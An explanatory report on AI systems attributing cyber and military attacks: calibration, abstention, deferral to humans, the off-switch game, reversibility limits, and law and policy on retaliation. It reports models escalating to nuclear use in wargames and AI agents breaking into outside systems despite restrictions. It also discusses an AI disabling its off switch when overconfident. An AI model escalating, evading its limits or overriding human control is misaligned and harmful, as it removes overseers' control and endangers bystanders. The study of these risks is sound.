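Deadlines also changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a time limit, but with one it became much more aggressive and won 75% of them. A model tested only without time pressure could therefore behave very differently in a crisis.

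It isn't clear how much of this aggression comes from the models and how much from the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. Each version had only a few runs, and the players could write their own moves, while players in Payne's games chose from a list, so League and Dawson can't say which difference mattered.

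A much larger test suggests that some models don't apply a stable threshold. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios in many variations, asking each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The order of the options changed between runs but the situation didn't, so a defender following a fixed threshold would have given the same answer each time.

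*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that open-ended wargames with language models can expose failures but can't establish that a model is safe to use in a crisis. One reason is that a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Researchers could test attribution more simply and directly by describing the same attack many times, changing only the probability that the suspect was guilty, and recording the probability at which each model switches from waiting to retaliating. They could then change how much harm each kind of mistake would do and check whether the switching point moves as the formula predicts.

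## Calibrated confidence and deferral as requirements for an AI

A stable threshold is little help if the probabilities compared with it are wrong. People worried about this have suggested restricting when an AI may act on an attribution. Under a threshold rule, the AI may respond by itself only if its probability of being right exceeds a set level, such as 90%, and tests show that its probabilities are calibrated. Under a referral rule, it never responds by itself and passes every attribution to a person. Under a reversibility rule, it may take steps that someone can undo, such as blocking an address for an hour, but a person must approve any others.

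### Correcting the confidence figures

Developers can often correct a system's confidence without changing its answers. They run it on solved cases that it didn't learn from, compare its confidence with the results, and adjust the confidence to match. In the earlier invented record of 100 attributions, the answers given at 95% confidence were right 75% of the time, so the simplest correction is to report 75% whenever the system produces 95%. If developers corrected the other rows the same way, no answer in that record would pass a 90% threshold.

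Recalibration converts a system's raw confidence scores into corrected ones. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a step function in which a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. It therefore can't fix the ranking of a system that ranks its answers badly.

### Declining to answer

In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should give no answer. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for no answer, the classifier should answer only when its top candidate has a probability above 1 − *c*. If the penalty for no answer is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 80%. The system only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

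Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. In attribution they are always estimates, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule isn't appropriate in that case. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) mentions one fix, which is to use a separate threshold for each class. Software that often blames Lazarus wrongly would then need more confidence to name Lazarus than to name anyone else.

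The harm a system does by not answering is also hard to quantify. For this reason, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener did without a figure for it and studied the trade-off between coverage and selective risk instead. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Here is an invented test on 100 solved attacks.

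| Answers only above | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 30 | 30% |
| 60% | 80% | 16 | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 5 | 10% |
| 90% | 20% | 1 | 5% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on it. A defender who can tolerate 10% errors would pick the 80% threshold and get 50 answers, while one who needs 80 answers would have to accept that 20% of them are wrong.

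With enough test cases, the chosen risk can come with a guarantee. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that an image recognition system's top five guesses would miss the right label at most 2% of the time, and the system still answered for almost 60% of the test images. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for language models without needing calibrated confidence, because it uses the confidence score only to rank answers and sets the threshold from cases with known answers. A threshold rule could therefore require a proven limit on the error rate among the answers acted on, which is closer to what a defender cares about than calibration is.

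### A list of suspects instead of a name

Conformal prediction gives a list of candidates that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For example, an analyst could take 99 solved attacks, note the probability that the software gave to the true attacker in each, and find the tenth lowest, which might be 15%. For a new attack, the analyst would then list every group to which the software gives at least 15%.

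If the new attack resembles the old ones, the list will contain the true attacker at least 90% of the time. The probability the software assigns to the true attacker is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, and only 10 of those positions are below the old tenth-lowest value. This holds even if the software's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor software produces long lists.

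A list of suspects can be enough to act on. If the only suspects are APT28 and Sandworm, a government can't tell which unit was responsible, but both belong to Russian military intelligence.

The 90% guarantee applies to all the lists together, though, and a defender is most likely to act on the short ones. Suppose the software produces one list for each of 1,000 attacks. Half of the lists have one name, and 80 of those names are wrong. The other half have more names, and 20 of those lists leave out the attacker. The guarantee is met because 900 lists contain the attacker, but a defender who acts only on the single-name lists targets the wrong party 16% of the time.

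### Comparing the machine's errors with a person's

When software declines to answer, somebody else has to handle the case, and that person may be no better at it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a system to take this into account. It learns from examples of an expert's past decisions as well as from the right answers, and hands over the cases where the expert is likely to do better. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for a fee *β* for asking, which could stand for the expert's time or the harm done by delay. If errors by the machine and the person are equally costly, the system should defer when

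$$P(\text{machine wrong}) > P(\text{person wrong}) + \beta$$

Suppose a person would get 30% of attacks wrong, whichever of the 100 attacks in the table they received. Working alone, the machine and the person would each make 30 errors. If the machine keeps the 50 attacks above the 80% threshold and the person takes the rest, the machine makes 5 errors and the person makes 15, for a total of 20. On these figures, a strict referral rule would cause 10 extra errors per 100 attacks.

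The gain depends on the person being good at different cases from the machine. If the person gets half of the 50 hard cases wrong, the total number of errors is back to 30. A fee for handing cases over also affects which ones the machine should keep. Between 60% and 80% confidence, the machine is wrong in 11 of 30 cases, or 37%. It should hand these over if there is no fee, but keep them if the fee is worth a tenth of an error.

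### What current models can do

Most recent tests use general questions, so they show how models can use their confidence but not how reliable their attributions would be. Models' severe overconfidence on threat reports is a warning for attribution. Even with a better confidence signal, the trade-off between coverage and accuracy on those reports was poor. When Qian kept only the 30% of group names that DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated most consistently, the share of correct names rose from 32% to 50% under strict scoring.

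On other questions, some models judge how likely they are to be right about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, recording how sure they said they were of each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both since replaced, each scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but one volunteer is weak evidence of how people in general would score. Five of the models did worse than the guesser.

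A model must also act on its confidence, which is a separate skill. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), calibrated confidence was by far the best predictor of when GPT-4o, an old model, declined to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were told how much credit they would get for declining. The models declined more often as the credit rose, but not often enough. When declining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong one, all four would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues blame this partly on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages developers to build models that guess.

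Those four models were leading models in late 2025, and the best have improved a lot since. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark of hard factual questions that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions. In November 2025 even the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A newer version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), drops questions that had become too easy, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 out of a possible 100 on it.

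The published figures also show that two strong models handle doubt very differently. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right and has a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% wrong and leaves the rest unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it gets about 59% right and under 5% wrong. About one in four of the answers Fable 5.1 gives is therefore wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Carbon would still score about 17 points more per 100 questions than a model that never answered. Carbon would be the better choice for a defender who would suffer serious harm from naming the wrong attacker, even though it gets fewer questions right.

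Smaller models can look cautious without following the confidence threshold they are given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed how often they abstained. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

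Training can help, though the results are mixed. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the confidence threshold, and it answered only 1% of questions when the threshold was 75%. When Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered more than 90% of them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a newer training method meant to make models adjust to the confidence level the user sets.

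In a safer design, the model supplies an answer and a score, and ordinary software recalibrates the score and compares it with the threshold. When Moon did this, the models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and their accuracy on the questions they answered was 71%, 82% and 89%. A change of wording can't make the software ignore the threshold, but the score it receives can still be bad.

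Testers should also distinguish uncertainty from refusal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) counts an abstention only when a model recognises that it can't answer, not when a safety policy stops it. The commercial models that refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face were following safeguards, so their refusals don't show how sure they were.

### Too few solved attacks

All these methods need cases with known answers, but the correct attribution is seldom known. In the invented record, 15 of the 20 answers given with 95% confidence were right, which is consistent with a true accuracy from about 51% to 91%. To show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than 5% of the time, testers would need 59 right answers in a row. To show that it is wrong less than 1% of the time, they would need 299.

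Moon's results show how much the number of cases matters. When one model was recalibrated with 100 labelled questions, the external threshold of 75% did worse than never answering, but with 200 it did slightly better. A foreign ministry that has confirmed a dozen attributions of state hacking in ten years has far fewer cases than that.

The confirmed cases are probably not typical either. Investigators tend to get confirmation when an attacker is careless, leaks something or gets caught, and careless attackers are easier to identify. A system tuned on those cases would be overconfident about careful attackers.

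Exercises are the obvious remedy because testers know the source of each attack the same day. They can fire mortars from surveyed positions or break into practice networks, but they can't easily stage an attack by a foreign intelligence service. Exercises are therefore much better evidence about an AI's judgments of places and machines than about its judgments of sponsors.

This is a good reason to calibrate each link of the chain separately, since a single overall confidence would hide how much better tested some links are than others. A defender might have thousands of test results for identifying which machine sent an attack, a few hundred for identifying which group's tools were used, and almost none for identifying who gave the order. An AI could then have permission to block a machine when it is 95% confident, because that figure is well tested, while any confidence it gave that a government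 was responsible would carry a warning that nobody had checked figures of that kind.

### Cases that the attacker chooses

The guarantees also assume that future cases resemble the solved ones, so they can fail even when nobody is cheating. Moon recalibrated models on one set of trivia questions and tested them on another about less famous subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the models did worse than if they had never answered. Qian found that ranking by confidence still helped on 30 newer threat reports, but the old cut-offs had to be reset.

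A deceiver can do far more damage than ordinary change, because the deceiver can choose cases that the system gets wrong. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of the tests where it reports 99% confidence. If an attacker finds a forgery that causes one of these errors, for example by reading the test results, they can use it in every attack. The system will then be wrong about all of their attacks, even though it was right in 99% of those tests.

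Testers can plant false clues in solved cases and measure how often the system still gets the right answer. Suppose its answers at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time on honest evidence and 20% of the time on forged evidence. Those answers would be right about 88% of the time if 10% of real cases involved forgery, and about 73% of the time if 30% did. Since nobody knows the true share, the system should report a range from 73% to 95%. A cautious rule would let it act only if the bottom of the range passed the threshold.

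This widens the uncertainty for good reasons, but it can leave a defender unable to act on anything. It also covers only the forgeries that testers thought of.

### Good averages and bad cases

An AI can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident in the cases that matter most, those that could start a war. Suppose a system makes 1,000 attributions at 95% confidence, and 950 are right. Criminal gangs carried out 980 of the attacks, and the system was right about 941 of those. Foreign governments carried out the other 20, and it was right about only 9, or 45%.

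On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books, but slightly underconfident about questions that nobody could have answered without being there. A single figure for all the questions would hide these differences.

It is right to check the dangerous category separately, but the shortage of cases again limits precision. Getting 9 out of 20 right is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 23% to 68%. That is still enough to show that the 95% figure is false, so even a separate check too small to establish a precise figure can stop an AI from acting.

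### When asking a person adds little

The argument for referring a decision to a person is that the person may have information the AI lacks and can be held accountable for the outcome. These advantages help little when the person has only a minute to decide. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had the final say but almost no information on which to base a decision.

More senior people don't always know more. At Qana, the battalion's officers did what a referral rule would require and checked with Northern Command, whose estimate of the distance was worse than their own.

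Referral can also fail when there are too many cases to review. If a system refers 1,000 attributions a day to one analyst, the analyst has 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. An analyst who finds that nearly all of them are right will soon approve them by habit, and automation bias makes that worse. If the system refers only the 50 it is least sure about, the analyst has nearly ten minutes for each but does not see the system's confident errors. Those would include a good forgery and most of the names at the top of Qian's consistency ranking. The analyst should therefore also receive a random sample of the confident answers.

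Passing the question to another AI saves time but may not add a real check. Qian had the two cheap models review whether each name they had extracted was related to the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 93.3% of the correct names as related, but also 92.5% of the names that the report had mentioned only as background. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 87.1% and 50.1%, which makes its review useful but still far from safe.

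Most of these problems have partial remedies. The reviewer can get evidence that the machine didn't use, such as a drone's video or a phone call to the owner of an address. Until someone answers, the system can default to safe actions, such as taking cover, saving the logs and isolating the affected machine. If it instead fires unless somebody objects within a minute, it treats a lack of response as approval, and the person is only nominally involved.

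Attackers can abuse a safe default. They might exhaust reviewers with a flood of doubtful alarms, or provoke a company into disconnecting its own servers. Either outcome is usually much less harmful than retaliating against the wrong party.

### When an AI has a reason to ask

So far, people have imposed deferral from outside. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an AI that wants to help a person would choose to defer. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. *U* may be negative, and the robot doesn't know its exact value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

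If the human always picks what is best for her, she stops the action exactly when *U* is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0) \;\ge\; 0$$

Waiting for the human's decision never hurts, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, because the decision gives the robot information it lacks.

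The same reasoning applies to retaliation. Using the earlier values, a correct strike is worth +1 compared with holding back, and a wrong one is worth −9. If an AI is 95% sure it has identified the attacker, striking has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. Asking a person who always knows the truth, and striking only if they confirm the attacker, has an expected value of 0.95.

Real reviewers make mistakes, so the next table uses the two reviewers from the earlier comparison. The first sees only the machine's display and approves 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The second has separate evidence and approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Holding back is worth 0.

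| Probability of being right | Strike at once | Ask reviewer with display only | Ask reviewer with separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2.00 | −1.88 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

At 95% confidence, asking the well-informed reviewer clearly helps, while asking the other helps very little. At 99%, the AI does better by striking without asking either, because the harm from the good strikes they would block outweighs the benefit of the bad strikes they would prevent. Deferring to the better reviewer stops helping at about 98.6%.

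Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that a robot certain of what its action is worth should defer only to a human who never errs. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people with limited rationality, showing that a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

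The car's confidence is justified, but an AI's may not be. Suppose an AI believes it is 99% likely to be right when the true figure is 70%. It expects 0.90 from striking and 0.87 from asking the better reviewer, so it strikes. Striking actually yields −2.00 on average, while asking would have yielded 0.09. Overconfidence removes the AI's reason to defer in the cases where deferring would help most. An AI that decides by its own calculation whether to defer does so reliably only if it is calibrated, so calibration and deferral are less independent than they look.

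Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, so making an AI more doubtful about everything isn't a solution.

The game also makes the human the robot's only source of further information. If the robot could learn the answer elsewhere, it might have reason to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. An AI tracing an intruder has many other sources, including machines it has no right to enter.

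### Limits that don't depend on the AI's judgement

People who want the final say even when an AI is sure have to limit what it is able to do, because they can't rely on its calculations to make it defer. A reversibility rule is one way to set those limits, and most of its terms are easier to test than an attribution. For example, an administrator can check in an afternoon whether a block can be lifted, but nobody can easily check whether 95% confidence in an attribution is well calibrated.

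If wrongly blocking a shop's address costs the shop €100 an hour, a block that someone corrects after an hour costs €100, and one that lasts from Friday evening to Monday morning costs about €6,000. An automatic expiry limits this loss, because if the AI's block ends after one hour unless a person renews it, a mistaken block that nobody renews costs the shop at most €100.

Small steps can add up, so the rule also needs a cap on how many the AI may take at once. Some steps only look reversible. A government can withdraw an accusation and an army can stand its forces down, but the other side may already have responded to the accusation or seen the forces move.

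The limits on an AI also have to work in practice. The Claude models that broke into outside systems were supposed to have no internet access. Anyone relying on an AI being unable to fire, log in or publish should try to get it to do each of these before connecting it to live alerts.

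## What law and policy require before a response

The 90% and 95% thresholds in the earlier examples came from weighing invented losses. The laws and policies that govern real responses use words like "feasible", "doubt" and "reasonable" instead of numbers. How much evidence a defender needs depends heavily on whether the response is firing a shell, going to war, hacking back or blocking an address.

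### Firing in an armed conflict

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When Britain ratified the treaty, it took "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds them anyway.

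This duty depends on which checks are feasible, not on reaching a set level of confidence. Suppose software is 99% sure of a mortar's position, a drone that could check it is already overhead, and waiting a minute would endanger nobody. The army hasn't done everything feasible until it looks. A rule that let an AI fire whenever its confidence passed 95% could therefore lead an army to break the law, even if the AI's figures were perfectly calibrated. For a patrol under fire with no drone, the only feasible checks may be a map and a radio call, as at Qana.

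If doubt remains after the checks, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for homes, schools and places of worship. The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. The threshold can hardly be any doubt at all, because a calibrated system almost always reports some. Under that threshold, an army could never act on a well-calibrated estimate of 98%, but it could act on an overconfident system's estimate of 100%. Britain applies the presumption only when there is "substantial doubt", and holds that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The Pentagon rejected such a presumption in its law of war manual until 2023, when it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

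An attacker who makes a reasonable mistake doesn't break these rules. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recommended against a criminal investigation. It reasoned that if precautions work in a very high share of cases, a few failures don't show that they are generally inadequate. This comes close to judging a system by its error rate, but an army can use this reasoning to defend an AI only if it has measured the AI's error rate.

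Human judgment and a demanding standard don't guarantee the right answer either. On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul watched a car for about eight hours, decided that its driver, who worked for an aid group, was an Islamic State bomber, and killed him and nine other civilians. The military's standard for the strike was "reasonable certainty". The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law, blamed confirmation bias among other things, and recommended assigning someone to challenge the identification before a strike.

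### Which state attacked

Once an armed conflict has begun, a commander has to know what the target is, but not who ordered the attack. A government that uses force against another state in self-defence has to know which state attacked it.

The International Court of Justice considered such a case in *Oil Platforms* (2003). In October 1987 a missile hit the tanker Sea Isle City near Kuwait, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. The following April an American warship struck a mine, and the United States attacked more platforms. The Court ruled that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible, and that it had not done so for either the missile or the mine.

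The evidence about the mine resembled the clues that cyber analysts use. The Americans had found other mines near the damaged ship, and the serial numbers matched those of mines aboard an Iranian vessel they had caught laying mines. But Iraq was also laying mines in the Gulf, and the mine that exploded left no serial number. The judges called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Nobody can tell from that phrase whether they thought it 70% or 95% likely that Iran had laid the mine. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the Court had never explained what standard of proof the United States had to meet.

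Lawyers also dispute whether an honest mistake excuses a state. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States argued that the crew had reasonably believed they were defending themselves. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on that argument. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

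The argument for excusing reasonable mistakes is that a state under attack can't wait for certainty. The main objection is that the wrongly accused state has done nothing to lose its legal protection from attack. If the mistaken attack were lawful, it is hard to see how the victim could lawfully fight back. If both could fight lawfully, the law would permit a war that began by mistake. In *Oil Platforms* the Court called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective", which supports the objection. Even under the more lenient view, a government that relied on an AI's untested 95% estimate would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable.

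### Governments that hack back

Most cyberattacks fall well short of justifying force. The victim state may still take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that the law allows when they are meant to make another state stop its own wrongdoing. For example, it could disable a server that the other state is using for the attack.

Under the rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk and may be responsible if the assessment is wrong, even if it was made carefully. If a government took 100 countermeasures, each based on an attribution that was 95% likely to be right, it should expect to break the law about five times. Calibrated estimates would let it predict the number of violations but wouldn't excuse any of them. The commission added that other justifications work the same way, which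 also counts against excusing a state that claims self-defence after an honest mistake. It also required countermeasures to be reversible as far as possible, much like the reversibility rule for an AI.

Before taking countermeasures against a state, the victim must also attribute the attack to that state. Private hackers' acts generally count as a state's only if the hackers acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. As far as anyone knows, no American official told OpenAI's agents to enter Australian government websites, so Australia could be certain that the agents were OpenAI's and still have no basis for countermeasures against the United States.

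Some responses require less proof. A state can expel diplomats without proving anything, because expulsion is lawful whether or not the other state did anything wrong. It may also plead necessity and disable a dangerous machine abroad without establishing who is behind it, but only if this is the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary norm at the UN. Under it, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the harm. The experts also wrote that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame its government, and that accusations should be substantiated. An analyst who followed this advice would have hesitated to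 blame Iraq for Solar Sunrise. But the experts didn't specify how good the evidence must be, or who must assess it. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2016 that states must act reasonably but don't need absolute certainty and don't have to publish their evidence.

### Companies that hack back

Private companies have much less freedom to respond. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and has no exception for victims, so a company that breaks into its attacker's machine can be convicted even if it identified the machine correctly. Many other countries have similar laws.

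The usual argument for the ban is that hacking back would often hit a bystander, like the 84-year-old in Lin's example. Supporters of hacking back reply that the police can't pursue every intruder, and that some measures, such as looking for stolen files on a relay, do little harm. But a company can break something even if it only means to look, and the relay's owner may not be able to tell the company from the original intruder.

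Members of Congress introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version became law. The bill would have let a company enter other people's computers to identify an attacker or disrupt an attack, if it notified the FBI first and did not destroy other people's data. The bill's preamble called for "a high degree of confidence in attribution", but didn't define that level of confidence or require anyone to test it.

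In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers, for use against foreign cybercriminals. Under his bill the president would determine who was responsible, but the bill sets no standard of proof. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Automation makes the problem of hijacked machines worse. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked many of the National Security Agency's secrets, told Wired about a programme called MonsterMind. He described software that would spot the start of a foreign cyberattack in internet traffic and block it, and could also strike back with no person involved. He objected that an attacker in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and that the software might then hit a Russian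 hospital. The agency declined to comment, and the public account rests on Snowden's word, so it isn't clear whether the agency ever built the part that struck back.

### Rules about machines

The main American policy on automated weapons wouldn't have covered MonsterMind. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) excludes cyber capabilities. For physical weapons, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment when deciding to switch the weapon on, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision and later co-wrote the study of automation bias with Kahn, told the news site Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

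The directive also requires realistic tests, including against enemies who adapt. The 2012 version, as quoted by the research group FAS, listed spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or things the operators did not mean to target. It is unclear whether that covers a shell that lands where the operators aimed, on a house wrongly identified as the source of an attack. The tests measure how well the weapon works, but nothing in the directive requires a system's stated confidence to match its accuracy.

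A new version may appear soon. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

Three days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice for organisations that use AI agents, including for cyber defence. It recommends human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", the ability to halt agents, and a way to reverse their actions where necessary. It also recommends giving agents more autonomy only as "confidence and assurance measures mature". This means confidence in the agent as a whole, not the agent's confidence in a particular attribution. The advice lets each organisation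 decide which actions are high-impact, so one might allow an agent to block a hospital's address without human approval.

The United States and China have put less in writing. After a summit in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The channel could help with attribution. Before treating an intrusion as an attack, a government could use it to ask whether the other side's AI had escaped.

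The two presidents met again on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major" military actions. Return fire from one battery is certainly a military decision but probably not a major action, so only the first description clearly covers it.

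In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI should always remain under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. An earlier promise was narrower but clearer. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree*, the White House stated in November 2024 that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

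| Rule or statement | What the evidence must show | Calibrated confidence? | Human judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | The target is military, after every feasible check | No | Assumed, not spelled out |
| Self-defence, in *Oil Platforms* | Which state attacked | No | Not addressed |
| Countermeasures | The accused state really is responsible | No | Not addressed |
| UN norm of 2015 | Nothing specific, but states should weigh all relevant information | No | Assumed, not spelled out |
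| US ban on hacking back | Nothing, since even a correct attribution is no defence | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon works in realistic tests | No | Yes, at "appropriate levels" |
| Australian guidance | Nothing about attribution | No | Yes, for high-impact actions |
| Bessent's account of the US–China agreement | Nothing | No | Yes, at least for major actions |

### Whether existing law is enough

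Governments disagreed over rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Russia argued that the law of war already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

There are good reasons to rely on existing law. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target becomes more demanding as drones and sensors improve, without a treaty amendment. A fixed threshold of certainty would suit some cases badly, since 90% may be too low for a target beside a school and too high for a crew with a missile approaching. Additional Protocol I also requires member states to review new weapons before using them, and a competent review of an AI that chooses targets would test how often it is wrong.

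Most governments at the conference thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. One difficulty is that courts judge a mistake by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the evidence at the time. If a commander switches on a weapon at noon and it picks a target at midnight, the court can ask whether switching it on was reasonable, but no person weighed the evidence about that target. The rule that people are presumed to be civilians when there is doubt has a similar weakness, because it protects them only if someone or something registers the doubt.

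Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate for treaty negotiations. Instead, a group of experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

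The definition of an autonomous weapon may matter as much as the legal form. China tends to count only weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off, according to Breaking Defense, and a ban on those would leave out nearly every system an army might want. CSIS would instead treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon. That could bring attribution software under Directive 3000.09 and its testing requirements, even when a person fires the gun. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the directive's existing definitions.

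US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Red Cross wants a treaty that preserves "meaningful human control". How much such a treaty would do depends largely on what "meaningful" requires. A rule that guaranteed a working radio or better-tested software might have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait, but merely requiring a person to make the decision would not have.
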